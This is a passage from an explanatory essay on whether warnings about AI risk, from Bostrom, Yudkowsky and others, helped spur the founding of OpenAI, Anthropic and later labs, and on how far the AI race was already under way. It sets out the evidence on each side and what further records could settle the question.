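Alexander allowed two exceptions. Being first would matter if AI could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became an enormous one overnight. It would also matter if one group worked out how to make AI safe, because it would be better for that group to finish before a careless one. But he thought nobody could keep control of an AI that improved that quickly, so people who expected such rapid improvement had the best reason both to call AI a race and to worry about safety. He complained that some politicians and commentators contradicted themselves. They dismissed the danger by saying AI was just another technology, then said that safety work would take too long because America had to win.

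Alexander's readers disputed his history on Astral Codex Ten. One argued that the United States dominated car manufacturing from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included two world wars in which trucks were important. Another replied that Germany was short of oil and factories and had not simply lost a contest over technology. The exchange weakens Alexander's examples, because a lead that fades after sixty years can still decide a war before then. His complaint about inconsistency holds up better, since it doesn't depend on the history of the car.

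In 2023, Alexander doubted that AI would improve itself explosively, because he thought a shortage of computing power would slow it down. Rendall and colleagues think the work AI coding agents do for AI companies may already show the early stages of this process. If they are right, AI development is more of a race than Alexander thought, and more dangerous for the winner.

### What alarmed Musk and Altman

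The charge that writing about AI risk produced today's AI companies depends on several causal steps. For some steps, the evidence of influence is that a person has credited a book or a writer with changing what they did. For others, the documents show only a motive, or only that one event came before another.

Chronologies are the weakest kind of evidence on this question. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists a research center on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014, then Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, puts Bostrom's book shortly before the founding of OpenAI. This order suggests that the warnings may have helped start a race, but many other things happened in AI during those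 years.

There is better evidence that warnings about AI influenced Musk and Altman. In August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In May 2015 Altman sent Musk his proposal for an AI laboratory.

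This is close to proof that the book influenced Altman. Its influence on Musk is less clear because he was worried before it came out. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could be dangerous. Talking to Hassabis and arguing with Larry Page may have alarmed him more than anything he read.

### From alarm to OpenAI

The founding emails show that Altman acted because he doubted that anyone could stop AI and wanted someone other than Google to build it first. The emails do not show how much particular writers influenced him, but he later commented on that himself.

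In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

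Altman's statement is the most direct testimony that warnings about a race helped to start one, and he was in a position to know. But he made it more than seven years after the event, and he had a reason to enjoy saying it, because Yudkowsky was one of the harshest critics of companies like his. The remark about the prize suggests that he was at least partly teasing, so "critical" may be an exaggeration, although his blog posts from 2015 support the general point.

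Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, not with warning about a race. Anyone who argues that a technology could destroy the world is also arguing that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and some readers will be more impressed by the power than by the danger. Others will accept both and decide that they should control the technology.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic and beyond

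The motive for founding Anthropic is also well documented. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) says that senior researchers left OpenAI together because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Transformer says they were alarmed by how fast the company was moving. Amodei told Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision" and better to leave and carry out one's own. His explanation is compatible with the safety concerns, but it suggests that the founders also wanted to run things themselves.

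The laboratories' funding is better evidence of the warnings' influence than the founders' recollections are. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He had become worried about AI through Yudkowsky's writing and had helped to found the Cambridge center in 2012. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. Neither funder was mainly looking for a good investment, and without the literature on AI risk they would have had little reason to pay for a frontier laboratory.

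*Pathways to AGI* concludes that Anthropic's success with Claude sped up the race that its founders had partly hoped to moderate. The founders also brought their methods from OpenAI, including Jared Kaplan's research on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. This research became the basis of Anthropic's strategy, and two companies were then pursuing the same approach.

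Anthropic may have played a part in the release of ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI had heard rumors in the fall of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then decided to release their own within weeks. Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude, which it was holding back for safety reasons. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's caution failed because OpenAI knew enough about Claude to fear it. But the account relies on people inside OpenAI, and the company had other reasons to release a chatbot, including learning how people would use one.

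The evidence for later companies is mixed. Musk said that he started xAI because he would rather take part in the race than watch it. When Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, the company said that safe superintelligence would be its only product and that its structure would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. Both men's motives therefore came from the same worries. *Pathways to AGI* also counts Mira Murati and Lilian Weng, who left OpenAI that fall, among the safety-minded leaders who moved to new and probably competing organizations. In their case the evidence shows only the order of events, and people leave companies and start others for many reasons.

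### The race that was already under way

Several large companies were competing over AI before Musk and Altman exchanged an email about it. In December 2012, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against one another for a tiny company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with two students, one of them Sutskever. Google won with an offer of $44 million. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, AlphaGo helped bring about China's national AI plan.

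The main technical advance, the transformer, also came from Google, whose researchers published it in June 2017. Nearly all of today's language models use this design, and OpenAI built GPT on it the following year. Computing also kept getting cheaper. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the computing power used to train leading models had been doubling about every six months since around 2010, well before OpenAI existed. At that rate, other companies would probably have discovered what large language models could do even without OpenAI.

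DeepMind's history shows that OpenAI did not start the race, but it is a poor example for this side of the argument because people who warned about AI risk were involved in DeepMind too. Its co-founder Shane Legg had worried publicly about the dangers of AI for years. Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first major investors, around the time of a Singularity Institute conference in 2010. Tallinn and Musk also invested.

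Google, Microsoft and Baidu are better examples because they wanted AI for search, speech recognition and advertising, and would have wanted it even if nobody had written about superintelligence. But in 2012 they were not trying to build AGI. Google later developed a capable chatbot, LaMDA, and kept it from the public until competition from ChatGPT pushed Google to release it. That restraint suggests that without OpenAI, the public race would have started later, though perhaps not many years later.

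### Would silence have helped?

People who defend the warnings reply that silence would not have prevented a race. They are probably right, since many companies had the money and a commercial reason to compete. But the warnings could still have done harm if they started the race sooner or brought more teams into it. Even a delay of two or three years would have given safety researchers more time, and in the 2013 model, fewer teams usually means less danger.

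The writing that inspired new companies also inspired much of the research on making AI safe, beginning with the program that Musk's gift paid for. Without that writing, Google and Microsoft might have reached the same point a little later, with hardly anyone working on safety. Nobody has a reliable way to judge whether the research outweighs the years lost.

Those who warned of a race could also have called for slowing AI down. Grace recalled that for about fifteen years, people in that circle had proposed to design a perfectly good superintelligence. When this proved too hard, they dismissed a slowdown because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace found this inconsistent, since they had been willing to attempt something at least as ambitious. Societies have held back valuable technologies before, including human cloning and many uses of genetic engineering, often without a treaty.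 Grace also noted that many people from the AI safety community had gone on to work on AI capabilities and even to run companies that did.

This suggests that the advice accompanying the warnings mattered as well as the alarm. A reader who was told that superintelligence was coming, that it might kill everyone and that nobody could stop it had few options besides building it more carefully. Altman reasoned almost exactly this way in his first email to Musk. A campaign to slow AI down might still have failed in 2015, since few officials had heard of the problem.

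Some of the missing evidence probably exists, and Google's plans for LaMDA before November 2022 would be especially useful. If the company had already set a date for a public chatbot, OpenAI changed little, but if it had shelved the idea, OpenAI and the warnings behind it mattered a good deal. Records from early investors in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could show how many would have invested in an ordinary AI company.

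Developers with no connection to writing about AI risk also provide evidence, but only if they acted before they could copy OpenAI. Wu Dao 2.0, an enormous language model from a Beijing laboratory, does not qualify because it appeared in June 2021, a year after GPT-3.

The order of events will matter most in judging the claim about China. If Beijing ever concentrates its computing power in a national AGI project, people who always expected a race and people who blame American rhetoric will both say they were right. Internal documents that give American plans as the reason would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Evidence that the project began before Americans were talking about winning would count heavily against the view that the race started as a fiction.
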